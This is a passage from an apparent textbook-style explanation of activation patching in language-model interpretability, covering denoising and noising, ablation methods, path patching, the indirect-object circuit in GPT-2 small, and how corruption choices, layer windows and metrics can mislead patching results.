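The choice of replacement sentences can change the result a great deal. Wang and colleagues studied a group of heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences with unrelated names in the same positions, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they instead used sentences with the same names but with the first two swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name. Testing only unrelated names would therefore have badly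 underestimated the heads' effect. The heads evidently pass on mainly where the repeated name first occurred and, to a lesser extent, which name it was.

In the position-only case, the normalised score would have been useless. Both sentences have the same correct answer, so the score's denominator, the clean logit difference minus the corrupted one, is close to zero. Wang and colleagues reported the logit difference itself instead.

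*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions. Its corrupted prompts change either the symbol that labels the correct option or the content of that option, so patching can trace each separately.

### Denoising and noising

The three-run procedure above is denoising, which copies clean values into a corrupted run. Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether that value is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Sufficiency and necessity are both relative to the pair of prompts. For example, patching a head may be sufficient to turn "Paris" back into "Rome", but only when the model is already completing a sentence about a landmark's location.

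The two tests can disagree because transformers are not linear. In a linear model they would agree because, as Pearl notes, changing a cause in one direction has an equal and opposite effect to changing it back. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show how much the tests can differ. In both, components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. In the AND circuit, C works only if both A and B have their clean values. In the OR circuit, one clean value is enough.

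| Patch | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A alone, or B alone | Not restored | Restored |
| Denoise C | Restored | Restored |
| Noise A alone, or B alone | Broken | Still works |
| Noise C | Broken | Broken |

Denoising finds only C in the AND circuit, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted, but it finds all three components in the OR circuit. Noising finds all three in the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit, because when A or B alone is corrupted, the other keeps C working.

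Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" only if both words are present. This makes it an AND circuit. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words as necessary, while denoising them one at a time identifies only the neuron.

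Denoising the neuron works because its clean value already reflects the clean head and embeddings. More generally, patching a late component can restore a behaviour without revealing anything about the earlier steps that produced that component's value. A successful denoising experiment shows that all the missing information passes through the patched location, but the circuit may extend much further back.

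The three heads in GPT-2 small that write the correct name resemble an OR circuit, since other heads largely compensated when they were removed. Detecting such redundancy by noising requires patching several components at once. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen and Yang (2025) report that standard methods of circuit discovery often find only part of an OR gate. They combine noising with denoising to distinguish AND, OR and ADDER gates. The inputs to an ADDER gate contribute additively, so both tests should detect each input, much as in Pearl's linear case.

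### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Noising is one of several ways to remove a component's contribution. The simplest is zero ablation, which sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt.

An example shows how they differ. A head writes 6 in some direction when the answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John". The two answers are equally common, and the clean prompt's answer is "Mary".

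| Ablation | Value after ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Mean | 5 | −1 |
| Resample, from a "John" prompt | 4 | −2 |

Most of the head's output is a constant 5, which carries no information about the name. Later components may still depend on this constant, and zero ablation removes it along with everything else. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a reason zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments. They chose mean ablation because it removes only what varies between prompts.

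Mean ablation gives different results depending on which prompts go into the average. Every sentence in the indirect-object task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, because the same token position can hold a subject in one template and a verb in another.

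A mean may be a value the component never produces. In the example, the head writes either 4 or 6 but never 5, and later components may respond to 5 in unusual ways. Resampling avoids this by using a value from a real run. However, a value from a "John" prompt also adds evidence for the wrong answer, so its effect combines removing a correct signal with adding a misleading one. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching from a corrupted prompt to zero or mean ablation, because it gives more control over what changes and tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

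### Path patching

Ordinary patching can show that a component matters but not which connections carry its effect. Path patching changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver.

Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace their circuit backwards from the logits. In their experiments, the sender was an attention head, and the receiver was either the query, key or value input of later heads or the final residual stream. They used an ordinary task sentence as the original prompt and a version with three unrelated names as the new one. The procedure has four steps:

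1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sender set to its value from the new prompt. Hold every other attention head at its original value, but let the MLP layers and normalisation recompute.
3. In this run, record what the receiver's input would be, for example the query of a later head.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with only the receiver's input set to the recorded value. Let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

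Holding the other heads fixed in the second step prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through them. If the logit difference falls in the last step, it depended on information carried by the connection between sender and receiver.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can separate two arrangements that ordinary patching can confuse. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also takes A as input and strengthens or weakens A's effect. For example, if A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and B copies A, then the clean output is 2 whether the model computes 2 × B, where A acts only through B, or A + B, where A also acts directly.

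| What receives the corrupted value of A | Output = 2 × B | Output = A + B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything after A | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 |
| Only the output | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary patching of A gives the same result in both cases. Patching only the path from A to the output changes nothing in one case and halves the output in the other.

The meaning of "direct" depends on what the experiment holds fixed. Wang and colleagues let MLP layers recompute, so the direct effect they measure from a head to the logits includes the MLP layers' responses to that head. Logit attribution excludes those responses. The two methods can therefore assign different direct effects to the same head on the same prompt.

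Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one connection to any set of paths between the input and the output. If a network has two layers, each of which adds its output to a running total, there are four paths, because information can pass through or skip each layer. The researchers rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input:

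output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

f₀ and f₁ are the two layers, and x₀ to x₃ are the four copies. Giving all the copies the same prompt reproduces the original network. To test whether f₁ ignores the output of f₀, a researcher changes only x₃ to another prompt and checks that the output stays the same. Pearl had already defined effects that pass through a chosen set of paths, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their calculation is a version of his definition for a network without randomness. Testing every path separately is impractical because the 24 attention and MLP layers in GPT-2 small form about 17 million paths, even before counting heads and positions.

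Researchers used the method to test Elhage and colleagues' account of induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In the simplest version of the account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its value only on the token it attends to, and its key on the output of a head that records the preceding token. The researchers substituted random text for the input to every path into two induction heads that this account leaves out. The simple account scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as replacing the input to all paths through the two heads, and 100% means the same prediction loss as the original model on every token.

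The score rose to 48.6% when they also allowed first-layer heads to pass on information from the token at their own position. Most of this gain came from the queries and values. The keys barely improved, which suggested that the induction heads also used information from tokens further back. The measure is strict, because errors in opposite directions on different tokens do not cancel. Even so, the experiment shows that a real mechanism can account for only part of what its heads do.

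### Why the model still works after a swap

When a vector is patched in from a different sentence, the model often gives a sensible answer to a slightly different question. To explain this, Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, hypothesize that the model's activations are sums of terms, each of which combines a vector for a filler with a vector for its role. In "the linguist will see the student", the filler "linguist" has the role of subject and the filler "student" has the role of object.

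The combination is a tensor product, which multiplies every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector. In a small example, let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), and let "linguist" be (1, 2), "actor" (4, 0) and "student" (3, 1). Each sentence then becomes a grid with one column for each role:

| Sentence | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| The linguist will see the student | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
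| The actor will see the student | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |

Replacing one grid with the other changes the subject and leaves the object where later layers can still find it. In a real model, the role vectors need not be so simple, and a matrix W turns the grid into an activation. Changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" should then change the activation by

W · ((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

where ⊗ is the tensor product. If this is correct, a researcher can construct a patch from one prompt's activation and the predicted change, without recording the activation on the other prompt.

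Zhang and McCoy tested this with prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the model should answer "linguist". They paired each prompt with one that had a different subject. For each layer of three language models, they trained a small encoder to approximate the activations from the fillers and roles. They then patched every layer and token position twice, once with recorded activations and once with the encoder's approximations, and compared how far each patch restored the source prompt's answer.

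| Model | Correlation between the two sets of scores | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

The constructed patches had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary ones. In both cases, the most effective position to patch moved from the subject in early layers to the final token in late layers.

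The test was easier than these correlations suggest. Each constructed patch started from a real activation, so the encoder had to predict only the part that changed with the subject. When Zhang and McCoy used encoders to reproduce whole activations for simple sentences, the encoders accounted for over 60% of the variation in the three language models, compared with over 90% in models designed to produce sentence embeddings. Patches at many positions probably also had little effect with either method, which would make it easier for the two methods' results to agree.

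The patching test also cannot distinguish the filler-role account from a simpler one. If the model had an unrelated vector for every combination of word and role, such as "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object", changing the subject would still add one fixed vector and subtract another. In the filler-role account, the same filler vector is used in several roles. Evidence for this comes from Zhang and McCoy's other experiments, including an exploratory one in which encoders generalised to combinations of fillers and roles that were missing from their training data. The patching results do support an assumption common to both accounts, that a model can store the subject as a separate, additive part of an activation. However, these results come from sentences with a fixed structure, and it is still unclear how well the explanation extends to ordinary text.

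## How did these methods reveal the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small?

Wang and colleagues started from the output of GPT-2 small and worked backwards. They first looked for the heads that write to the logits of the two names, then for the heads that control where those heads attend, and finally for the heads that detect the repeated name. They found the heads at each stage with path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, then examined the heads' attention patterns and outputs to work out what each head did.

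In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct name is "Mary" and the repeated name is "John". The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, so patching them into an important connection should lower the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

### The heads that write the name

The researchers began by patching the direct path from each head to the logits at the final token. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered it sharply, and patching heads 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

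The three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this on 500 sentences, the researchers projected each head's output onto the unembedding vectors of the two names. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. This projection is logit attribution without the scaling from the final normalisation. The researchers had already found the heads by path patching, and used the projection to describe what they do.

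To check whether the three heads copied names only in sentences of this kind, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that position. For all three heads, the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three name mover heads.

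Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the researchers reversed the sign of these heads' outputs, the heads passed the same copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers speculated that these negative name movers, which reliably work against the right answer, hedge the prediction, which would reduce the training loss when the model is wrong. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) suggests that the one active negative head in its version of the circuit in GPT-2 medium may specifically lower the logit of the repeated name.

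Later tutorials usually begin with logit attribution instead. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a widely used software library, applies it to eight prompts with an average logit difference of 3.55. The logit lens shows no ability to do the task before layer 7. Nearly all of the final logit difference comes from the attention heads in layer 9, and the heads in layers 10 and 11 reduce it. The rise comes mainly from heads 9.6 and 9.9, and the fall mainly from 10.7 and 11.10. For this first step, logit attribution gives much the same answer as path patching with a fraction of the computation, but it can't find the earlier heads, which have little direct effect on the logits.

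### The heads that steer attention

If the name movers copy what they attend to, explaining why the model chooses "Mary" requires explaining why they attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Attention depends on keys and queries, and the researchers reasoned that the key at "Mary" probably holds little information about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence. They therefore patched the paths from each earlier head to the name movers' queries at the final token.

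Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect. When the researchers patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads evidently steer the name movers away from the repeated name, so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

These heads attend mainly from the final token to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They could pass on which name is repeated (a token signal), where that name first occurred (a position signal), or both. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the two names in the opening clause reverses the position signal. Using random names removes the token signal, and making "Mary" the repeated name reverses it. Combining these changes gave six conditions, with the following average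 logit differences:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here position is 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and token is 1, 0 or −1 for original, random or reversed. Position has more than twice the weight of the name itself in the formula. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. In that case, the name movers attended to "John" and copied it almost as strongly as they had copied "Mary" with the original signals.

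The researchers expected the position signal to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but they did not establish this. The signal probably does not encode the name's absolute position, because adding text to the start of the sentences barely changed the result (3.57 compared with 3.56).

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that that guess was wrong. They examined the attention outputs of GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of learned features. Three features in layer 5 mattered for the task, and all three seemed to respond to repeated names that had earlier appeared just before or after "and".

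They then tested this idea without the autoencoders. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from very different sentences. These sentences had other names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but the repeated name was still on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. The position signal mostly encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The text that Wang and colleagues added had no effect because it didn't change this.

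### The heads that detect the repetition

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John", but they attend to the second one, so earlier heads must have moved the information there. The researchers patched the paths from earlier heads to the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values, and found that the values mattered most. Four earlier heads had a significant effect through the values.

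Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Induction heads attend this way when they continue repeated text, and they need an earlier head to record at "went" that the preceding word was "John". Path patching into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at that position identified two such earlier heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

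To see whether these heads play similar roles elsewhere, the researchers tested them on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most strongly to a token's earlier copy. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five at attending to the token after that copy, and 2.2 and 4.11 were the top two at attending to the preceding token. This is good evidence that the attention patterns are not limited to sentences about Mary and John.

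The duplicate token heads and induction heads also produce the position signal. Patching in their outputs from sentences with the position signal altered lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in their outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions lowered it by less than 8% as much. The token signal presumably has a simpler source, since the S-inhibition heads can read the name "John" at the position they attend to.

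Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 to the circuit, though their roles are less clear. Head 5.8, for example, puts less than 0.1 of its attention on "went". Head 0.10 attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name in ordinary text, but it did not stand out as a duplicate token head on random tokens.

The evidence for this part of the circuit is weaker than for the name movers. The researchers did not examine the weights to check how the duplicate token heads match one token with another. They also did not explain how induction heads, which normally help predict the next token, come to supply a position signal.

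Ordinary activation patching gives similar results. TransformerLens uses corrupted prompts that differ only in the second occurrence of the repeated name. Patching the residual stream shows that the relevant information stays at that position until layers 7 and 8, then moves to the final token. Patching single heads identifies heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 before the move, and heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 during it.

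The notebook then patches attention patterns and values separately. The patterns matter for the early heads and the name movers, because these heads attend to different places in the two prompts. The values matter for the S-inhibition heads, because these heads attend to the second occurrence of the name in both prompts but pick up different information there.

### The backup heads

Most groups in the circuit contain several heads that do much the same thing. The researchers simultaneously knocked out the three name movers they had found to check whether they had missed any, and the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%.

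They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still knocked out. Heads whose direct effect had been small were now the main contributors. The researchers selected the eight heads with an effect above 2% that were not already in another group and called them backup name movers.

Before the knockout, four of these eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already resembled weak name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copied both names about equally, 11.2 favoured the first "John", and 9.7 attended to the second. The knockout also made both negative heads suppress the correct name less strongly, and 10.7 even began to favour it.

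Logit attribution can badly mispredict the effect of removing a head. In an example run in TransformerLens, head 9.9 contributes 2.99 of the 3.55 logit difference, so based on its attribution, removing it should leave about 0.57. When its output at the final token was set to zero, the logit difference fell only to 2.92. Head 10.7's contribution rose by about 1 and head 10.10's by about 0.8. The final normalisation also changed, but only by about 4%, far too little to explain why the logit difference stayed so high.

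Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. A comment on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a recorded discussion with three of the researchers, describes a similar but weaker effect in GPT-Neo, which was apparently trained without dropout. So dropout is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

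With the backup heads included, the circuit has 26 heads:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
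| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate when the name movers are missing |

The exact list depends partly on cut-offs like the 2% threshold. In an earlier abstract, Wang and colleagues counted 28 heads.

### Three tests of the circuit

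The researchers proposed three criteria for judging whether a circuit explains a behaviour. All three use F, the average logit difference after knocking out some set of heads.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the full model. The researchers knocked out every head outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where they play no part in it. This left 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the original value.

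This test left the MLP layers in place. Knocking out only the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP layer had little effect, but knocking out all of them except the first gave a logit difference of −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on computation that the circuit does not describe.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit much of what the model uses. If the model has two mechanisms arranged as an OR circuit, a circuit with just one of them would perform perfectly, but knocking out that one would disable the circuit and leave the model unharmed. Completeness tests for such omissions. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

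incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

should be small. Even if each head is counted only once, regardless of position, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. The researchers tried random sets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps.

The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose knockout left the largest gap between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's. Starting from an empty set, they drew ten heads at random at each step and added whichever one widened the gap most. This greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of the sets it found consisted of heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, a mixture with no obvious meaning. Such large gaps are strong evidence that the model contains other ways of doing the task, although they don't show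 how much the model relies on those ways in normal operation.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. A head passes if, for some set K of other heads in the circuit, knocking it out along with K gives a clearly different result from knocking out K alone. For example, with all four S-inhibition heads knocked out, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. Restoring head 8.10 raised it to 1.01, but restoring head 7.3 raised it only to 0.43. Every head had some K for which it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value. This is a low bar, because the researchers could choose a favourable K for each head. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely passed, with a change of 0.04.

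Faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit, as a simpler circuit shows. The researchers took 13 heads, leaving out the backup and negative heads and the less clear heads found through the keys. This smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Knocking out random sets or whole groups of heads made the smaller circuit diverge from the full model, which could still compensate for the missing heads. The greedy search, however, found similarly large gaps between the full model and each circuit.

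### Sentences that trick the model

The circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so repeating both names should disrupt it. To test this, the researchers inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two parts of the prompt. As a control, they used "John" in the inserted sentence instead. This kept the passage the same length but left "Mary" as the only name that occurred once.

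| Prompts | Average logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task sentences | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra "John" | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra "Mary" | 1.23 | 23.4% |

Because the control slightly improved performance, adding a sentence cannot by itself explain the errors. This is a modest but successful prediction from the circuit. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

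The model's successes are harder to explain. A model that discarded every repeated name would have no basis for choosing between "Mary" and "John" here, but GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about three quarters of the time. The researchers observed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but left the mechanism for later work.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on 200 prompts of this kind and another 200 in which "Mary" appeared three times. They expected it to fail, but it did better than the full model:

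| Prompts | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

This happens because researchers run a circuit on its own by knocking out everything outside it. In ordinary task sentences, only the second "John" repeats an earlier name, so the circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at that position. Isolating the circuit therefore knocks out the same heads' activity at the second "Mary". Without that activity, the circuit cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated, and it always suppresses "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John".

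Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits contained all the heads of the original and differed only in having extra connections from the added names. The overlap in connections with the original circuit was 92% when "Mary" appeared twice and 85% when the name appeared three times. The heads seem to be useful well beyond the original sentences, but the exact circuit that Wang and colleagues identified was specific to their prompts.

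### Lessons about the methods

The researchers found patching powerful but easy to get wrong, particularly when choosing replacement values. In early versions, they knocked out heads by replacing their outputs with averages over the task sentences. Knocking out the duplicate token and induction heads then had little effect, because the averages still carried the information that some name was repeated. The importance of these heads became clear only when the researchers averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

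The backup heads showed that an intervention can change the mechanism under study, since knocking out one part of a model causes others to compensate. The induction heads showed that a head known for one function may serve another in a new circuit. According to TransformerLens, the model may have reused these heads because they already responded to repeated tokens.

The results were also averages over many prompts, and the logit difference varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 40%. The researchers had no good explanation for this variation. They suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different sentence templates, and that they had found the circuit most active across the whole set.

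The researchers said they chose this task because it has a clear right answer and a simple procedure for reaching it, which made them more likely to find distinct steps carried out by distinct heads. They called this "streetlight interpretability", because it means looking where the light is good, and warned that most behaviours of language models are probably harder to explain. Even within this circuit, they could not fully trace what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend, and suspected that many components each contribute a little.

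## When can a patching result mislead?

In a patching experiment, researchers choose how to corrupt the prompt, which tokens to change, how many components to patch at once and how to measure the output. Any of these choices can change which parts of a model appear to matter. The best-studied example concerns where language models recall facts, a question Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

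### Causal tracing of facts

Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embedding of every token in the subject's name, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restored the clean activation at one layer and token position and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Adding noise works on any factual prompt because it doesn't require a second prompt with matching words.

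On 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15. Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. At the last subject token, restoring only the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered at most 1.6.

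Meng and colleagues also restored the stream while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, so their effect must have passed through the MLP layers above. Doing the same with the attention outputs had no comparable effect. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

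### Noise or a different name

Zhang and Nanda re-tested this claim in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". This let them compare adding noise with swapping the subject. They patched five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. Across different numbers of adjacent layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

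They suspect that noise disrupts the model itself. Noisy embeddings never occur in training, so the model's components may respond to them in ways they never would to real text. They looked for signs of this in the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where the circuit is known, by corrupting the second "John" in "Mary and John … John". On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend to "John" instead, as they should. With noise, the heads put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

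The researchers then restored the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. This brought back all the clean logit difference after a name swap (a score of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49). Noise also made head 0.10 appear harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found it helps.

This is good evidence that noise can distort a result, but Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the peak for factual recall is not real. Noise also does not always give the sharper peak. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. The two kinds of corruption also remove different information, since noise can hide even the fact that the subject is a landmark. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in a similar word and using noise only when no suitable swap exists.

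### Windows of layers

Meng and colleagues mostly restored several adjacent MLP or attention layers together, because restoring a single layer had little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer on its own and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect in probability, as in the original study, patching the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

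Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one separately. When researchers patch only one layer, the next still computes its output from a partly corrupted stream, but patching both prevents this. The layers may also achieve something together that none achieves alone. Measuring the effect in probability adds a further distortion. Suppose that "Seattle" competes with one other word, the corrupted logit difference is −4, and patching each of two layers adds 2. Patching either layer raises the probability of "Seattle" from 2% to 12%, a gain of about 10 points, while patching both raises it to 50%, a gain of 48 points. The use of probability cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% across both metrics.

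"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends patching single layers first, and patching a window of adjacent layers together only if the individual effects are too small to see. A peak from a five-layer window reflects the joint effect of all five layers and gives little evidence about the middle layer alone.

### What each metric can hide

The importance of the subject's last token also depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of MLP patching over all layers, once for the subject's last token and once for its middle tokens. The table shows the last-token total divided by the middle-token total.

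| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the effect is measured by probability, as Meng and colleagues did, the last token matters more with either kind of corruption. When it is measured by logit difference and the corruption is noise, the middle tokens matter more.

Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer, because it cannot fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the corrupted run gave the original answer, "Mary", a probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower this probability by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which required a drop of about 0.027. Head 11.10, one of two negative name movers, caused a drop of 0.022 and went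 undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" started at 0.0005, and this metric missed both heads. Logit difference detected both in both experiments.

The choice of metric can change even the sign of an effect. In a task where GPT-2 small completes a date with a later year, patching after corrupting the input with noise made attention head 6.1 look helpful when measured by probability but harmful by logit difference.

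A metric can also mislead when it divides by a small probability. An earlier metric for arithmetic includes the gain in the correct answer's probability divided by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Swapping the numbers in the prompt makes the corrupted-run probability tiny, so small differences between layers look large.

Zhang and Nanda generally recommend logit difference, but it can rise simply because a patch has damaged the model. A patch that erases the model's preference between two names can score 0.5, even if the model no longer predicts a name at all.

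One remedy is to check the total probability of the possible answers. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studied how language models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". It counted a patch as changing the answer only if "dog" and "cat" together kept a probability of at least 0.30. With this requirement, patching in random vectors of the same length as real ones changed the answer in only about 2% of cases.

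Another option is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the patched run's whole output distribution with the clean run's, so damage is harder to miss. But it also registers changes unrelated to the choice between two names.

### Which token to corrupt

The choice of token can determine which part of a circuit appears. Zhang and Nanda patched every head in GPT-2 small after two different changes to "Mary and John … John", using logit difference as the metric.

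| Change to the prompt | Name movers found | S-inhibition heads found | Negative name movers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| "Mary" and the first "John" become random names | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

After the first change, both names are still in the prompt and the model only has to choose the other one. Restoring one S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, which probably explains why this has more effect than restoring most single name movers. After the second change, the prompt no longer contains "Mary" for the name movers to copy, so redirecting their attention can't help, but a restored name mover writes the name directly to the output.

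A researcher who tried only one of these changes would have missed half of the mechanism. Zhang and Nanda therefore suggest corrupting different tokens wherever the task allows. Even then, they did not recover the whole circuit and concluded that Wang and colleagues' path patching and manual inspection had been necessary.

### Self-repair

Patching can also mislead because the rest of the model changes in response, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for such self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They removed attention and MLP layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's output at the final token with outputs from other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the actual drop in that logit when the layer was removed.

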